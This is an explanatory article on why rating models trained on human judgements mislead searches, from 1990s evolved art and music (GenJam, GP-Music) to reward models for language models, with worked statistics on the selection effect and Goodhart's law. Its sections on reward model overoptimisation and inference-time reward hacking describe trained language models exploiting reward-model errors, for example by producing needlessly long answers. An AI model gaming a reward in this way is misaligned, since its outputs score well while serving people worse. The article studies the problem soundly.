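# Why rating models trained on human judgements fail when a search relies on them

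## Searching with human ratings, and handing the rating to a model

Researchers train a rating model, usually a neural network, on human ratings or choices so that it predicts how a person would judge something new. They use these models to search for things whose quality no formula captures, such as a pleasant melody, a striking image or a helpful answer. A computer can produce thousands of candidates, but a person can judge perhaps a few hundred before tiring. Researchers therefore train a model on those few hundred judgements and let it score the rest.

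A model that predicts human ratings well in tests often gives its highest scores in a search to candidates that people do not much like. A search here is any procedure that produces many candidates and keeps those with the best scores. Researchers met this problem with rating models in the evolved art and music of the 1990s, and again when they began to train language models on human preferences. The early cases all grew out of interactive evolution, an evolutionary search in which a person's judgement determines which candidates survive and breed.

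### One round of interactive evolution

Evolutionary search is loosely modelled on biological evolution. A program keeps a population of candidates, such as pictures or tunes, and builds each one from its genotype, a coded description such as a list of numbers. The better candidates become parents, the program makes altered copies of them, and the cycle repeats. A formula called the fitness function usually measures how good each candidate is, but in interactive evolution a person judges them instead.

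Takagi's 2002 survey of about 250 papers, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, dates the field from 1986, when the biologist Richard Dawkins published *The Blind Watchmaker*. Dawkins had written a program to show that selection, repeated over many generations, can produce complicated forms. *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* describes a screen with one branching figure, a "biomorph", in the middle and its offspring around it (fourteen, according to the website's correction of his memory). Nine numerical genes determined a figure's shape, and a mutation raised or lowered a gene's value slightly. The user clicked on the offspring to breed from, it slid to the centre, and a new brood appeared. Dawkins started with tree shapes and, by small steps, bred figures that looked like insects and flowers.

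Biomorphs had one parent each, so the program never combined two of them. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, added mating and a much more open genotype. Each image came from a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates x and y. A mutation might swap one function in the formula for another, wrap a term in a new function, or replace a whole branch with a random one. Mating could cut a piece out of one parent's formula and insert it into the other's. The user looked at a grid of 20 to 40 results and picked one or two to reproduce. Sims also evolved plant shapes from lists of parameters. Acceptable plants typically took 5 to 20 generations, and interesting images often took 10 to 40. The selected formulas were several lines long, and users mostly gave up trying to understand them, but they only needed to choose between the results.

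*Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a later system that let people evolve pictures of shoes, faces and chairs. It gives a simple example of a complete round, which goes as follows.

1. Population: the program draws 20 lists of 20 random numbers. An image generator, a neural network that the researchers had already trained on pictures of the chosen kind, turns each list into a picture.
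2. Rating: the person looks at the 20 pictures and marks those with traits worth keeping.
3. Selection: the marked pictures become parents and stay in the population, and the others drop out.
4. Crossover: to make a child, the program takes two parents at random and copies each of the 20 numbers from one parent or the other with equal chance. A face with the right hair and a face with the right pose can in this way produce a face with both.
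5. Mutation: with a probability of one half, the program adds random amounts to a candidate's numbers. The person sets the size of these changes with a slider.

If the person marks three pictures, the next population consists of those three, 15 children and two new random pictures, which bring in features that no parent had. Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to recreate a target picture and found that the process sometimes lost the best image.

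Marking favourites is the simplest kind of rating. In other systems, the person scores every candidate, and the program gives high scorers a better chance to breed. A score carries more information than a mark, but it requires more thought from the person.

### What the ratings cost

In *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli (1998) evolved short tunes with a program that used either a person or a trained network to rate them. The person rated 20 candidates a generation for 10 generations, or 200 in total. The network rated up to 500 candidates a generation for 50 generations, or up to 25,000 in total, which is up to 125 times as many. Populations of that size are common when a formula does the rating. Sims gives 100 to 1,000 or more as normal for genetic algorithms, the best-known family of evolutionary searches. Biles and Eign point out in *GenJam Populi* that a search can run for hundreds or even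 thousands of generations once an algorithm can at least determine which of two candidates is better.

A person cannot come near these figures because of user fatigue, the tiredness and boredom that limit how many candidates one person can rate. In an earlier survey, Takagi put the limit at 10 to 20 generations and named fatigue as the method's biggest remaining problem. Most candidates are poor, especially early on, and the person must stay alert through all of them to catch the few that show promise. Fatigue also keeps populations small and generations few. In *Life with GenJam* (1999), an account of his jazz-improvising program, Biles explains that this forces the designer to use bolder mutations, so that each change has a fair chance of making an improvement the listener can notice.

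Human ratings are inconsistent as well as scarce. Takagi notes that a person may rate the same picture or sound differently the second time. He thinks evolutionary search can tolerate much of this inconsistency, because the person is usually looking for a region of acceptable results and cannot tell neighbouring results apart. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for a model that learns from the ratings, because it limits how accurate any such model can be.

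These problems are worse for music. A person can look at 20 images side by side on a screen and quickly reject most of them. Tunes have to play one after another, each at its own speed, and a listener who wants to compare the third with the seventeenth must remember the third. Takagi therefore says that population size is limited by screen area for images and by the capacity of human memory for music and film. At ten seconds per tune, a generation of 20 takes more than three minutes to hear, the 200 tunes in a hand-rated run take 33 minutes without replays, and 25,000 tunes would take almost 70 hours. Rating also requires an unusual kind of listening. Biles observes that most people hear music in the background, and that even professional music teachers had trouble forming a stream of opinions while the music was still playing.

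Designers have tried to get more out of human raters. Takagi reports that a coarser rating scale significantly reduced fatigue in tests. Biles and Eign gave several listeners their own boxes with "good" and "bad" buttons, hoping that a group would supply ratings faster and more reliably than one person. Bontrager and colleagues restricted the search to shoes or faces so that users would spend less time looking at meaningless images. None of these measures would make it feasible for one person to give 25,000 ratings.

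### Training a model to rate

In 1991, Sims had already suggested a more radical remedy, which was to save the choices people make over many evolutions and build a system that generalises from them to what makes an image visually successful. He called this a difficult challenge. Others soon took it up, and Takagi's survey lists 16 papers on predicting ratings up to 2000.

Predicted ratings can reduce the person's work a little or replace it entirely. In one use that Takagi describes, the program sorts the candidates on the screen by predicted rating, which makes comparison easier and leaves every decision to the person. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems*, used predicted scores to reduce the user's work in designing a tiny mechanical resonator. Johanson and Poli let the network replace the listener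 for a whole run. A wrong prediction does more harm when the person does less of the judging. If the program places a bad candidate first on the screen, the person sees it and passes over it, but in an unattended run the same candidate becomes a parent and its descendants fill the next generation.

The first step in building a rating model is choosing its input. The network can receive a melody as a sequence of pitches or an image as pixels, or it can receive the candidate's genes or a short list of measured features. The model cannot take into account anything the input leaves out. For example, a network that receives pitches but no durations must give the same score to two tunes that differ only in rhythm, however differently people hear them.

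The labels, which are the human judgements the model has to reproduce, come in several forms. A person may score each candidate, for instance from 1 to 100. A listener may press a key for "good" or "bad" while the music plays, as in Biles's program, and the total of the presses becomes the score. Or a person may make a pairwise comparison, judging which of two candidates is better without scoring either. Picking one image from a grid of 20 implies 19 such comparisons, since the person preferred that image to each of the others. With comparisons, people do not have to keep a numerical scale consistent over an hour of rating, but a single comparison does not show whether both candidates were good or both were bad.

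Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, in many small steps. With scores as labels, each step reduces the average squared gap between the network's output and the human score. With comparisons there is no target number, so researchers usually have the network assign a score s to each candidate and convert the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

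If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made.

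To test the model, researchers leave some of the ratings out of training. With 200 rated tunes, they might train on 160 and hold back 40. The model's average error on those 40 is its held-out error, which should be compared with a simple baseline. If a listener scored nearly every tune between 40 and 60, a model that always answers 50 would rarely be off by more than ten points, but it would be useless for choosing between tunes.

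### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When researchers report that a rating model "works", they may be answering any of these questions:

- Does the model reproduce the ratings in its training set?
- Does it predict held-out ratings, from the same people and for the same kind of candidates?
- Do people like the candidates that a search finds when the model supplies the scores?

A good fit to the training ratings is weak evidence that a model can rate new tunes. A network with thousands of weights can memorise 160 scores, including the effects of slips and changes of mood, and still predict the score of tune 161 badly. Testing on held-out ratings exposes this memorising, so careful studies report the results.

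Held-out ratings do not show whether people will like what a search finds. The 40 held-out tunes in the example come from the same runs as the other 160. A person steered those runs, and they contain the ordinary mixture of bad, middling and decent candidates. Held-out error is an average over that mixture. A search guided by the model reaches candidates unlike those in the mixture and keeps the few with the highest scores, including those the model has overrated. Its results can therefore be poor even when the held-out error is low.

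Conversely, a search might do well with a model that looks inaccurate, provided that the model's mistakes leave the order intact among the best candidates. Selection depends more on the order of the scores than on their size. Biles makes this point about human marks in his own program, where breeding works as long as the better candidate scores higher, whether by one point or by thirty. A model that rates every tune exactly 20 points too high has a large held-out error but ranks the tunes perfectly.

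Only people can establish whether people like the results, and they have to judge what the search actually produced. What such a test shows depends on who judges, since the person whose ratings trained the model may have tastes that strangers do not share. It depends just as much on what the results are compared with. Almost any search beats random tunes, so a harder standard is what a person finds by hand in a much smaller run. Johanson and Poli judged the tunes from their unattended runs pleasant but in general less nice than those found by hand. Such tests require the human labour that the model was supposed to save, so it is tempting to report only the model's held-out error.

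The same questions apply to searches that involve no breeding. In best-of-n selection, a system produces n candidates, for example 16 answers to one question, and keeps the one that the rating model scores highest. This amounts to a single generation of evolution with one survivor. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer, receives the model's score as a reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, it shifts towards producing whatever scores well. Researchers who work on language models call the rating model a reward model and usually fit it to pairwise comparisons. A larger n corresponds to more candidates in an evolutionary search, and a longer training run corresponds to more generations. Both select more heavily on the model's scores, with no further human judgement unless somebody arranges for it.

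## Why a model that fits past ratings can misjudge new candidates

A search that selects more heavily on a model's scores also selects more heavily on the model's mistakes. Some of those mistakes come from the ratings, which may be too few, may drift with the rater's mood, or may include no examples of certain kinds of bad candidate. The model's input may also leave out something that people respond to. The search makes the problem worse by moving into regions that nobody has rated and keeping the candidates that the model overrates.

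### Gaps and flaws in the ratings

A rating model often has far more inputs than ratings. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and one person might rate 200 such images. Many different sets of weights then fit the ratings equally well but give different ratings to new images, and some of them fit only by chance. Suppose a listener likes five of ten tunes and dislikes the other five, and a program describes each tune by 512 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a falling fifth. A feature that has nothing to do with the listener's taste and occurs in half of all tunes has a 1 in 512 chance of perfectly separating the liked tunes from the disliked ones. If all 512 features were like this, on average one would do so. If the model relies on that feature, the search will favour tunes that have it.

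More training on the same ratings does not help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models of every size they trained did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

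More ratings cannot fix a model whose input omits something people respond to, such as a tune's rhythm. The omission does the most harm when a search can improve what the model measures in ways that worsen what it doesn't measure. For example, a model might rate posters by the size of the headline and picture, without measuring the empty space between them. If people preferred the larger headlines and pictures among the posters they rated, the search will enlarge both until the poster is cramped, and the score will rise throughout.

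The effect of missing information is hard to isolate in practice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, once with the question and once without it. One model's accuracy peaked at best-of-64 with the question. Without it, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256. But accuracy did not clearly decline when the researchers masked the question and kept its place in the input, or when they removed the questions from a second set of problems. Missing information was therefore not enough to cause the failure, and the unfamiliar form of the input may have contributed.

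Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the candidate. Averaging can reduce random inconsistency, since the mean of four independent ratings of a tune varies half as much as a single rating. A steady drift does more harm because a model can learn it. Suppose a listener grows impatient during a session in which the tunes happen to gain fast notes. Later tunes get lower scores for the same quality, and the model learns to score fast notes lower. The model still does well on ratings held out from that session because they contain the same drift. Ratings also depend on the other candidates shown. A middling image may get 70 points among poor images and 40 among good ones, but the model's input doesn't include those other images.

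Some kinds of bad candidate may be missing from the ratings. In interactive evolution, the person discards unpromising types early, so their descendants never appear. A training set of published songs or photographs contains even fewer failures. Suppose the rated tunes use between three and eight different notes, and people prefer those with more variety. With no ratings of tunes outside that range, a model can learn that more variety is always better. It will then give its highest score to a tune with 30 different notes, which sounds random.

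An unguided program might rarely produce a tune like that, but a search is likely to find it. Each generation descends from high-scoring tunes, so the features that raised the score become more pronounced, even beyond the range of the rated examples. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the candidates a model was trained on and those it must judge. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. A search using that model makes answers longer even when extra length no longer improves them. The researchers had seen trained language models give very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

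### Why the winner is overrated

Even without distribution shift, a search tends to pick candidates whose scores the model has overestimated. This is the selection effect. To see how it works, write the model's score for a candidate x as

m(x) = h(x) + e(x)

where h is the score a person would give and e is the model's error. A candidate can come first because people would like it, because the model overrates it, or through some of both. Errors may average zero over all candidates, but they do not average zero among winners, since a large positive error helps a candidate to win.

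Decision analysts know the same effect from choosing between investments or projects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. This gap between estimate and true value shrinks when the options really differ. When their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54, according to the 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

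We can calculate the size of the effect in a larger search if h and e are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let c be the average value of the largest of n draws from that distribution. There is no exact general formula for c, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several accurate ways to compute it. The variances of h and e add, so m has a standard deviation of √2 and the winner's expected model score is √2·c. Half of the variance in m comes from h, so on average a candidate's human score is half its model score. The winner's expected human score is therefore c/√2.

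| Candidates (n) | Winner's model score | Winner's human score | Best human score among the n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The model overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, however many candidates there are. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, separates this kind of overstatement from regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available. With 1,000 candidates, the overstatement is 2.29 points and the regret is 0.95. Both grow with the number of candidates, but so does the winner's human score. A longer search using a model with errors of this kind therefore still finds better candidates, even though the model is a poor guide to how good the winner is.

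Gao and colleagues give a general rule for model errors that are normally distributed and independent of the human score, h. When a candidate's model score is above average, the fraction of the excess that reflects a higher h is, on average, the variance of h divided by the sum of the variances of h and the error. A less accurate model makes the search less efficient, but the average human score never falls as the model's score rises. If people like the results of a longer search less than those of a shorter one, the errors must either depend on h or not be normally distributed, or both.

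### How one candidate in a hundred can spoil a search

In the next example, the model is more accurate on almost all candidates. Suppose 99% of candidates are familiar, meaning they resemble the rated ones, and their human scores follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% are of an unfamiliar kind that people dislike, with a human score of −1. The model's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar candidates and 3 for unfamiliar ones. Numerical integration gives the following results.

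| Candidates (n) | Searches with an unfamiliar winner | Winner's human score | Winner's human score if all candidates were familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.93 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 46% | 1.12 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 97% | −0.86 | 3.44 |

The winner's human score peaks between 100 and 200 candidates and then falls. By 10,000 candidates, it is much lower than the score of about 0 that a randomly picked candidate would get, while the winner's model score has risen to about 6.5. This is overoptimisation, which means searching so hard against a rating model that its scores rise while humans rate the results lower.

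Ordinary tests can easily miss this fault. Mean squared error weights each group by its size, so it rises only from 0.25 to about 0.34 (0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 9). The correlation between model scores and human scores falls from 0.89 to 0.86. About two in three held-out sets of 40 candidates would contain no unfamiliar candidates, and if all the held-out ratings came from an earlier run without such candidates, the measured error would stay at 0.25.

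A search picks the candidate with the highest model score, and unfamiliar candidates are overrepresented among high scorers. They make up 1% of all candidates, but 20% of those with a model score above 3, 74% of those above 4 and 98% of those above 5. As a search draws more candidates, the winning score rises, and the winner is more likely to be an unfamiliar candidate, the kind the model judges least accurately.

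Gui and colleagues express this with a curve that gives the average human score at each rank in the model's ordering. The average result of best-of-n depends only on this curve, and mainly on its top 1/n. At n = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of model scores. A fault confined to the top 0.1% hardly matters when n is 10, but it can determine the outcome of most searches when n is several thousand. They also prove that best-of-n results cannot get worse with larger n unless the curve turns down somewhere. Finding such a turn requires human ratings of the candidates that the model ranks highest, and a random sample contains few of them.

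### When more search stops helping

The decline in the last example is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies when this happens or how bad it gets. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further selection on the measure is merely useless, and strong when it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

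A very high model score can come from a very good candidate, a very large error or a mixture of the two. If errors are normally distributed, each further increase in error reduces the probability by a larger factor. An error of 4 standard deviations is about 33 times less likely than one of 3, and an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than one of 5. An error large enough to produce an extreme score by itself is so unlikely that the candidate must usually be good as well. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls slowly as errors grow. If it falls with the fourth power of the error's size, an error of 51 is only about 8% less likely than one of 50. The winner of a large search is then the candidate with the largest error, and such errors are as likely in bad candidates as in good ones. The Laplace distribution is the borderline case. Each further point of error reduces the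 probability by the same factor, so beyond some level a higher score is no further evidence of quality.

Gui and colleagues work out how bounded human scores, such as those on a scale from 1 to 100, affect best-of-n.

| Model's errors | Winner's expected human score as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Rises towards the highest possible score |
| Laplace, independent of quality | Rises to a plateau below the highest score |
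| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns in the end to the average of unselected candidates |
| Normal, with the widest spread on bad candidates | Can fall below that average |

When human scores have no upper limit, the value of selection depends on how the tail of the model's errors compares with the tail of the human scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a search that accepts every candidate the model rates above a threshold, which is raised indefinitely. If the errors are independent of human scores and their tail shrinks faster than any exponential curve, the average human score of the accepted candidates grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the human scores have a sufficiently lighter tail, that average falls back towards what it would be without selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results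 in which selection stays useful as long as true quality has the heavier tail, because extreme ratings then come mostly from exceptional candidates.

Heavy-tailed errors can cause problems even under mild selection with a measure that looks excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that, with such errors, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. By this rule, a search could narrow the candidates to roughly the top half with a correlation of 0.9, and to the top 14% (best-of-7) with a correlation of 0.99. Narrowing them to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

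However, a test with small n may miss a decline that appears only at larger n. In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues found clear declines for the heaviest-tailed errors but none for the mildest of their heavy-tailed distributions, although their theorem implies that a decline must eventually occur there too.

### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these theorems assume that the model makes the same kinds of errors on good and bad candidates. The example with 1% unfamiliar candidates breaks this assumption, so the result falls even though the errors within each group are normal. Rating models are likely to break it too, because people rate few candidates of the kinds they dislike, which leaves little training data on those kinds.

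Kwa and colleagues show that selection can fail even when a model rates every outstanding candidate correctly. In their example, human scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the model makes no errors on candidates scoring below −1 or above 1. For those in between, its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 2. As the threshold rises, the average human score of the accepted candidates approaches 0, the same as with no selection, because extreme model scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which errors have mean zero and the same standard deviation at every level of quality, but the error distribution has the heaviest tail for the worst candidates. In that case, stricter selection makes the result worse without limit.

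Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the case of two groups, correct and incorrect answers, whose model scores are both normally distributed. With few candidates, the group with the higher average tends to win. With many, the group with the wider spread wins, even if its average is lower. They estimate that the incorrect answers catch up at about

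n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 points apart and incorrect answers have a standard deviation larger by 0.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is larger by 1, the crossover comes at about 7. The estimate leaves out how common each group is, which can matter a great deal. For the example with 99% familiar candidates it gives a crossover of just over 1, but the unfamiliar ones do not win half of the searches until n is somewhat above 1,000.

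*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves true quality. Some real models reach it much sooner than others. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should never cause true quality to decline, but Gao and colleagues observed such a decline in their experiments with language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality depend on each other, so that a search for high scores finds features that people dislike.

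*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls as n increases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gui and colleagues found no such decline on the same problems with their own four reward models and up to 256 answers. In a broader test of 65 combinations of task and reward model, they found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. That test used only 32 answers per prompt, too few to expose a fault confined to the top 1% of scores. Measuring the top of the ranking separately also showed no clear advantage in that test, because ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good at predicting where a limit on n would help.

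## Evolved melodies: GenJam and GP-Music

Evolved music was an obvious place to try a rating model because tunes take so long to hear. Two programs from the 1990s, GenJam and GP-Music, had problems at different stages. GenJam's network apparently could not predict a listener's reactions well enough to be useful. GP-Music's network predicted held-out ratings with a small average error, but the tunes it selected were worse than those a person had chosen.

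### How GenJam breeds its solos

GenJam, short for Genetic Jammer, is a jazz-improvising program that Biles has developed since 1994 and performs with on stage. Most evolutionary programs look for one best candidate, but GenJam needs its whole population because it assembles each solo from many short pieces. It has two linked populations, one of 64 measures (single bars) and one of 48 phrases, each a list of four measures. To improvise, the program strings phrases together at random, using eight for a 32-bar chorus.

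A measure consists of eight numbers from 0 to 15, one for each eighth note of the bar. A 0 is a rest, a 15 holds the previous note, and the numbers from 1 to 14 pick notes from a scale that suits the current chord. The same numbers therefore produce different melodies over different chords. The table of scales in *Evolutionary Music*, a conference tutorial (Biles, 2004), lists G as the fourth note over a C major seventh chord and F as the fourth over a C minor seventh. The code allows almost 2^32 measures, or about four billion, and none contains a note that is wrong by music theory.

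Biles gives one phrase as an example. These are its four measures, with the score that each had collected from a listener:

| Measure | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No. 23 | 14 14 13 14 13 12 12 11 | 7 |
| No. 14 | 11 11 10 11 15 12 13 14 | 26 |
| No. 59 | 15 0 12 11 10 9 15 0 | −9 |
| No. 8 | 7 8 9 10 11 9 8 7 | 18 |

Measure 59 starts by holding the last note of whichever measure comes before it. A rest follows, then four descending notes with the last one held, then another rest. The phrase containing this unpopular measure still had a score of 25.

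The scores come from a mentor, a person who listens to GenJam improvise and types "g" for good, "b" for bad, or nothing. Each "g" adds a point to both the measure and the phrase that are playing, and each "b" subtracts one. Because people need time to react, the program delays the feedback window by two beats for measures and by a full measure for phrases. To find the right delay for measures, Biles hid quotations from well-known tunes among random measures, asked mentors to type "g" when they recognised something, and checked how many keystrokes landed on the right measure. He also tried giving mentors separate keys for measures and phrases, but they could not decide quickly enough which they were judging.

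To breed new measures, GenJam draws four at random and uses the two with the highest scores as parents. It cuts both parents' codes at the same random point and swaps the ends to produce two children. It then alters one child in a standard way of developing a melody, such as transposing it, playing it backwards or turning it upside down. The two children replace the two lower-scoring measures. In each generation, GenJam replaces half of the measures and half of the phrases this way.

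Biles let visitors to a student technology fair train their own soloists, and the visitors tended to report that each generation was better than the last. The sessions were informal, and the visitors were people who had stopped because they liked the music. Still, the sessions suggest that the program worked with a human mentor, so the breeding process would not explain the failure of a network that took the mentor's place.

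### A network in place of the mentor

Sharing the job among several listeners, as Biles and Eign did, still requires people to hear every bar. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA* (interactive genetic algorithm), tried to supplement the mentor with a neural network. They used cascade correlation, with training data from populations that mentors had already trained.

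Cascade correlation builds a network while training it, so researchers don't have to choose the network's size in advance. At first the inputs connect directly to the output, and training adjusts these connections until the error stops falling. The procedure then adds a unit and adjusts its incoming connections so that its output correlates as closely as possible with the remaining errors. It freezes those connections, links the unit to the output, retrains the output connections and repeats the process with another unit, which also receives the outputs of the earlier ones. However, when the ratings are inconsistent, part of the remaining error is noise, and additional units can fit that noise.

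The authors reported that the approach failed. Their abstract gives no error figures and does not specify the network's inputs or labels, although the labels were presumably the scores that measures and phrases had collected from mentors. *Evolutionary music*, a review of the field (Loughran and O'Neill, 2020), reports Biles's explanation that people hear music in complex and subtle ways that statistical models such as neural networks capture poorly. In his tutorial, Biles wrote of neural networks as judges of music in general that they seldom generalise, that the features they receive do not capture the essence of the music, and that they ignore context.

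"Complex and subtle" is hard to test, but the remark about context is specific, and GenJam's design shows why context matters. In *GenJam in Transition*, Biles (2002) points out that a lick (a short jazz phrase) only makes sense with the chords underneath it and the licks on either side. GenJam picks phrases at random, so a phrase's neighbours change from one hearing to the next. A mentor who types "b" may dislike how two phrases join, even though they would have accepted either one elsewhere. Measure 59 doesn't even determine its own first sound. A network that receives only a measure's eight numbers has to predict the mentor's reaction from those numbers, even if the mentor was reacting to something else.

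The scores would also have been awkward to use as labels. The 48 phrases have 192 places for 64 measures, an average of three each, and a measure that appears in six phrases will collect more keystrokes than an equally good one that appears in only one. Biles also saw some mentors type on every beat and others only once in several measures, so a score of 10 could be lukewarm from one mentor and enthusiastic from another. Breeding still works because it only compares scores within one population, but a network trained on populations from several mentors has to treat their scores as if they were on the same scale.

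The data were also scarce. One population supplies at most 64 rated measures and 48 rated phrases, and breeding has removed many of the bad ones by the end of training.

Even a network that predicted the mentor's opinion of every measure could have spoiled a solo. If the population converges on variations of one theme, the soloist plays that theme over and over, which Biles calls "the lick that ate my solo". A human mentor hears the repetition and can start typing "b". A network that scores each measure separately gives the tenth copy the same high score as the first, and breeding then makes more copies. Biles partly guarded against this with alterations that restore variety, such as one that replaces the most common measure in a phrase.

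### Doing without scores

GenJam already had one way of playing that did not involve scores. Jazz soloists often "trade fours", taking turns to improvise for four bars each. In *GenJam in Perspective*, Biles explains that the program does this with a human player by converting the player's last four bars into its own code, altering them with the same operations it uses in breeding, and immediately playing the result. Nobody has time to reject a poor response, so the alterations must produce something acceptable every time. Biles found GenJam's full solos competent but seldom compelling, and thought trading fours was probably the most convincing part of its performances.

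By 2002 he had removed explicit scores from the solos as well. His tutorial of 2004 describes how the new version builds a soloist.

1. The program selects 16 four-bar licks from a database. Biles had converted these licks by hand from a published collection, *1001 Jazz Licks*.
2. The licks supply all 64 measures and the first 16 phrases.
3. The program creates the other 32 phrases by crossing existing ones, using a form of crossover that preserves the intervals between neighbouring notes.
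4. While the human player is soloing, the program can cross a measure he has just played with one of its own that starts and ends in a similar way, and keep the better-fitting child.

Biles reasoned that evolutionary programs usually generate candidates blindly and depend on scores to separate the good from the bad, but that his generators now contained so much musical knowledge that the scores were unnecessary: "If generators are good, no need to test." He then asked, only half seriously, whether the program still counted as evolutionary, since it no longer really searched for anything.

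This avoids the selection effect altogether, because the program no longer looks for the highest score. Human judgement comes in earlier, through the choice of licks and the design of the alterations. But the program probably cannot produce anything much better than its source material. The evidence that the new version plays well is Biles's own opinion from performing with it. His long experience of playing with both versions gives that opinion some weight, but it is not a comparison by independent listeners.

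### GP-Music's tunes and ratings

Brad Johanson wrote GP-Music in 1997 for a master's degree at the University of Birmingham, supervised by Riccardo Poli. According to Johanson's *GP Music System Page*, the first version, which used a human rater, dates from that spring. He then added networks that could do the rating, and these were the subject of his thesis, *Automated Fitness Raters for GP-Music System* (1997).

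Many of the details below come from Thomas Arnold's summary of Johanson and Poli's work for a machine-learning seminar at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2012–13. A candidate in GP-Music is a small program that produces a tune by applying functions to notes and rests. For example, "play two" applied to C and D gives C D. "Play twice" turns that sequence into C D C D, "play and mirror" turns it into C D D C, and "add space" puts a rest after each note.

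The first tunes were often extremely short, extremely long or mostly silent, so Johanson and Poli limited the length and the number of rests. With only the functions "play two" and "add space", the tunes were poor and unstructured. The full set of functions produced more harmonious tunes. When they also added chords and restricted the notes to C major, the tunes became considerably more interesting. As in GenJam, changing what the program could generate clearly affected the quality of the music.

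Users normally gave each tune a score from 1 to 100. Johanson and Poli also tried pairwise comparisons, with five possible answers ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", from which the program calculated scores. Users had to compare every tune with every other, so a generation of 20 required 190 comparisons. Arnold describes the procedure as more exciting for the user but extremely slow. It does not seem to have produced better training data either, since Biles says the networks trained on direct 1–100 ratings "worked less badly".

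### A small network that slides along the melody

The network that replaced the listener received a tune as a row of numbers, such as 49 for C, 51 for D and −1 for a rest. Each unit on its first level took a few neighbouring notes as input. For example, if each unit covers four notes and starts two notes after the previous unit, an eight-note tune needs three units, which cover notes 1 to 4, 3 to 6 and 5 to 8. Two more levels combined the results in the same way, and an output unit turned them into a rating from 1 to 100.

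All units on a level shared the same set of weights, with one weight for the first connection of each unit, another for the second, and so on. Units that covered four notes therefore needed only four connection weights on that level, however long the tune was. Johanson and Poli had good reason to keep the number of weights small, because the network had only 100 ratings to learn from. Sharing weights also meant that a pattern learned at the start of one tune affected the rating when it occurred at the end of another. Convolutional networks, which became the standard tool for recognising images, share weights across positions for the same reasons.

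Biles notes that GP-Music's tunes had a single voice and notes of equal length, so the pitches and rests in the input described each tune completely. Missing information about the melody was a likely problem for GenJam's network, but it cannot explain GP-Music's failure.

The coding may still have made learning harder. Replacing a C with a D changes the input by 2, while replacing it with a rest changes the input by 50. The rest therefore changes a first-level unit's weighted sum 25 times as much as the D does, although a listener may care more about the change to D.

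### What an error of seven points means

One interactive run of ten generations gave Johanson and Poli 200 ratings. They trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other 100. Arnold reports an average test error of 7.16 points "after optimisation", on a scale from 1 to 100, and says the researchers regarded an error of about 7 as a success.

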